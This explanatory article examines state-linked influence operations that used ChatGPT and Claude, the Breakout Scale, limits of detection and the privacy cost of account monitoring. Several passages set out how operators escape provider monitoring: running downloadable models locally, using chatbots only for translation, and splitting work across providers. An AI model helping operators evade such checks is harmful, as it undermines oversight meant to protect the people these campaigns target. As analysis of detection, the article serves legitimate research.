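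In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused, and the user paused.

At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered most of the topics in the refused plan, and OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report also mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes on the same themes. The posts didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

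The refusal therefore didn't prevent the campaign, and OpenAI couldn't have learned what happened next from the refusal alone. OpenAI learned of the launch from a request to edit a document, which a check on single messages might easily have let through as office work.

The campaign did badly anyway. No version of its YouTube video had more than four views by late November, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI warns that it probably found only part of the material.

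The account also contained reports on a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters the effort was "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Some claims in the reports matched public evidence, such as one about a fake obituary for a living dissident. Others can't be checked from outside, and people reporting to their superiors have a motive to exaggerate. Even so, one update recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or 0.3%, had over 300 shares or comments.

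### Seven reporters who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that hid behind invented journalists and a fake think tank. Iranian operators invented the journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and to write pitches to editors under seven false names. Nearly 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

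Polishing an article for someone who writes English as a second language is a legitimate use of a chatbot, and a single request may contain no sign that the byline is false. It is much more suspicious when one group of accounts submits articles under seven different bylines.

The articles appeared in real outlets, but those outlets had different standards. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names Daily Kos, an American news site where one persona posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review before publication. It also names Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors, according to a count by NBC News, and has since removed their author pages. Only the Middle East Monitor example suggests that the operators fooled an editor.

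OpenAI considers both operations similar to those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI mattered more than that to the Iranians. He told NPR that a few years ago they would have had much more trouble writing English that legitimate outlets would publish. The two views are compatible, since writing fluent English may have been the hardest part of the old method for the Iranian operators.

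Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles by members of the group were still appearing in October, so Meta's action hadn't stopped the operation elsewhere.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based on how far content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it.

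| Category | How far the content spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several platforms without breaking out, or several communities on one platform | The Malaysian election platform |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some breakout to real audiences | The International Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The articles by seven invented reporters |
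| 5 | Celebrities or other public figures amplify it | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call to violence | None of these cases |

Parts of the same operation can fall into different categories. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Iranian articles in Category 4 but the same operators' social media comments in Category 2.

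The Russian operation is the first that OpenAI has rated Category 5. Its operators claimed that they posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, the story reached the Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. The operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and NPR quotes Linvill as saying that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

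The categories don't measure audience size. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category 3 because no mainstream outlet seemed to have picked up its content. The Godsin articles reached the low end of Category 4 by appearing on African news sites, although the largest related Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. OpenAI has observed that operations reach further when they get into established media than when they rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the scale partly guarantees it, because appearing in mainstream media defines Category 4.

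The companies also have to interpret the scale. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category 3 because it saw them on several channels and platforms, even though it found no evidence of a wider audience. It put the Malaysian operation in Category 2, although that operation also used several platforms and had no known breakout. A one-category difference may therefore reflect the company's judgement as much as the operations' reach.

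A rating doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. A million people may see a story and reject it, while a message to a few election officials could do serious harm in Category 1. The scale is still useful for checking operators' boasts, because it depends on evidence that content has spread, and it keeps attention on distribution. Of the six Rybar tweets that came from a single prompt, one got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The posting account probably mattered far more than the AI-written text.

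### Operations that nobody counts

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases to publish and says they aren't typical of misuse. Companies also have a reason to publish investigations that went well, and an operation that nobody noticed can't appear in a report.

The selection probably makes operators look clumsier than they are. Iranian officials named their institutions while talking to Claude, the Bangladeshi operator put "fake news" in the program's name, and the Russians in Latin America gave OpenAI their internal reports. An operator who used the chatbot only for translation and not for planning would be much harder to find.

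It may also make AI-assisted campaigns look weaker than they are. Most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no real engagement, partly because the company stopped some operations early. The Decoder reported that none of the first operations OpenAI published in 2024 rated above Category 2. By 2026, one had reached Category 5. Operators may have improved, or investigators may now be finding a different kind of operation.

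A provider can estimate the total number of operations by comparing its list with one from outside researchers. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose the provider finds 30 operations, the researchers find 20, and six are on both lists. The provider has found 30% of the researchers' operations, and if it found the same share of all operations, there are about 100. The method requires independent lists, but investigators exchange tips, which makes the lists overlap more, so the estimate would be too low.

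A single provider also sees only part of an operation that uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Sharing indicators can help companies connect these pieces, provided each company keeps records and has someone reviewing them.

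When operators download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no account to watch or ban and no stored conversations to search. The user in the Takaichi case claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

Companies can still monitor accounts at other points. If operators rent a downloadable model from a hosting company, that company could review their accounts. Social media companies can watch the accounts that post the content, whichever model wrote it, and in the Takaichi case they seem to have removed many of them. Some operators also keep using commercial chatbots for convenience. The Chinese user described a network with its own local models but still used ChatGPT to tidy up reports.

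If more operators switch to local models, providers will find fewer operations. The number of published cases will then fall even if abuse doesn't, and people could easily mistake that drop for success.

### The privacy objection

Account monitoring requires companies to keep and analyse what people write to a chatbot, including their political opinions. The methods that identify a propagandist would also work on a union organiser or a dissident who writes under a false name. Anthropic connected three Iranian operations to named state institutions by combining what users had said in conversation with public sources. For one operation, it also used account telemetry (technical data about an account's activity) and linked the operation to a director-level official. A government that obtained such data about its own critics could use it to identify them.

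Users could also object that, after an investigation, Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which gives them little idea of when that might be. Someone who manages 50 accounts for honest clients could be flagged for the same reasons as the Kenyan operator, and a stranger might then read conversations that have nothing to do with politics.

The providers mainly respond by limiting what staff read. Anthropic can look for patterns in summaries without names before anyone opens a conversation, and people are supposed to become involved only when there is reason for suspicion. Users can appeal against OpenAI's decisions. In the influence cases, Anthropic mostly names organisations and not individual users, although someone described as "a former Sputnik Moldova editor-in-chief" is fairly easy to identify.

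Monitoring can also protect the privacy of people who aren't users. One operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and profiled people inside Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It also used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those contacts were unaware that an AI was involved, so they probably couldn't have complained about it.

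Summaries don't remove the conflict between privacy and detection. A rule that discards small groups, like Clio's, protects individuals but can hide an operator who works alone with one account. To ban anyone, staff have to trace a suspicious pattern back to particular accounts, which ends those users' anonymity. Deleting conversations after a few days would protect millions of innocent users, but it could also have prevented staff from connecting the refused plan against Takaichi with the status report two weeks later.

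A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations quickly, keep flagged ones longer, and let an outside auditor check who read them and why. Users could judge this compromise better if each provider published how many innocent people's conversations its investigators read for every operation they found.
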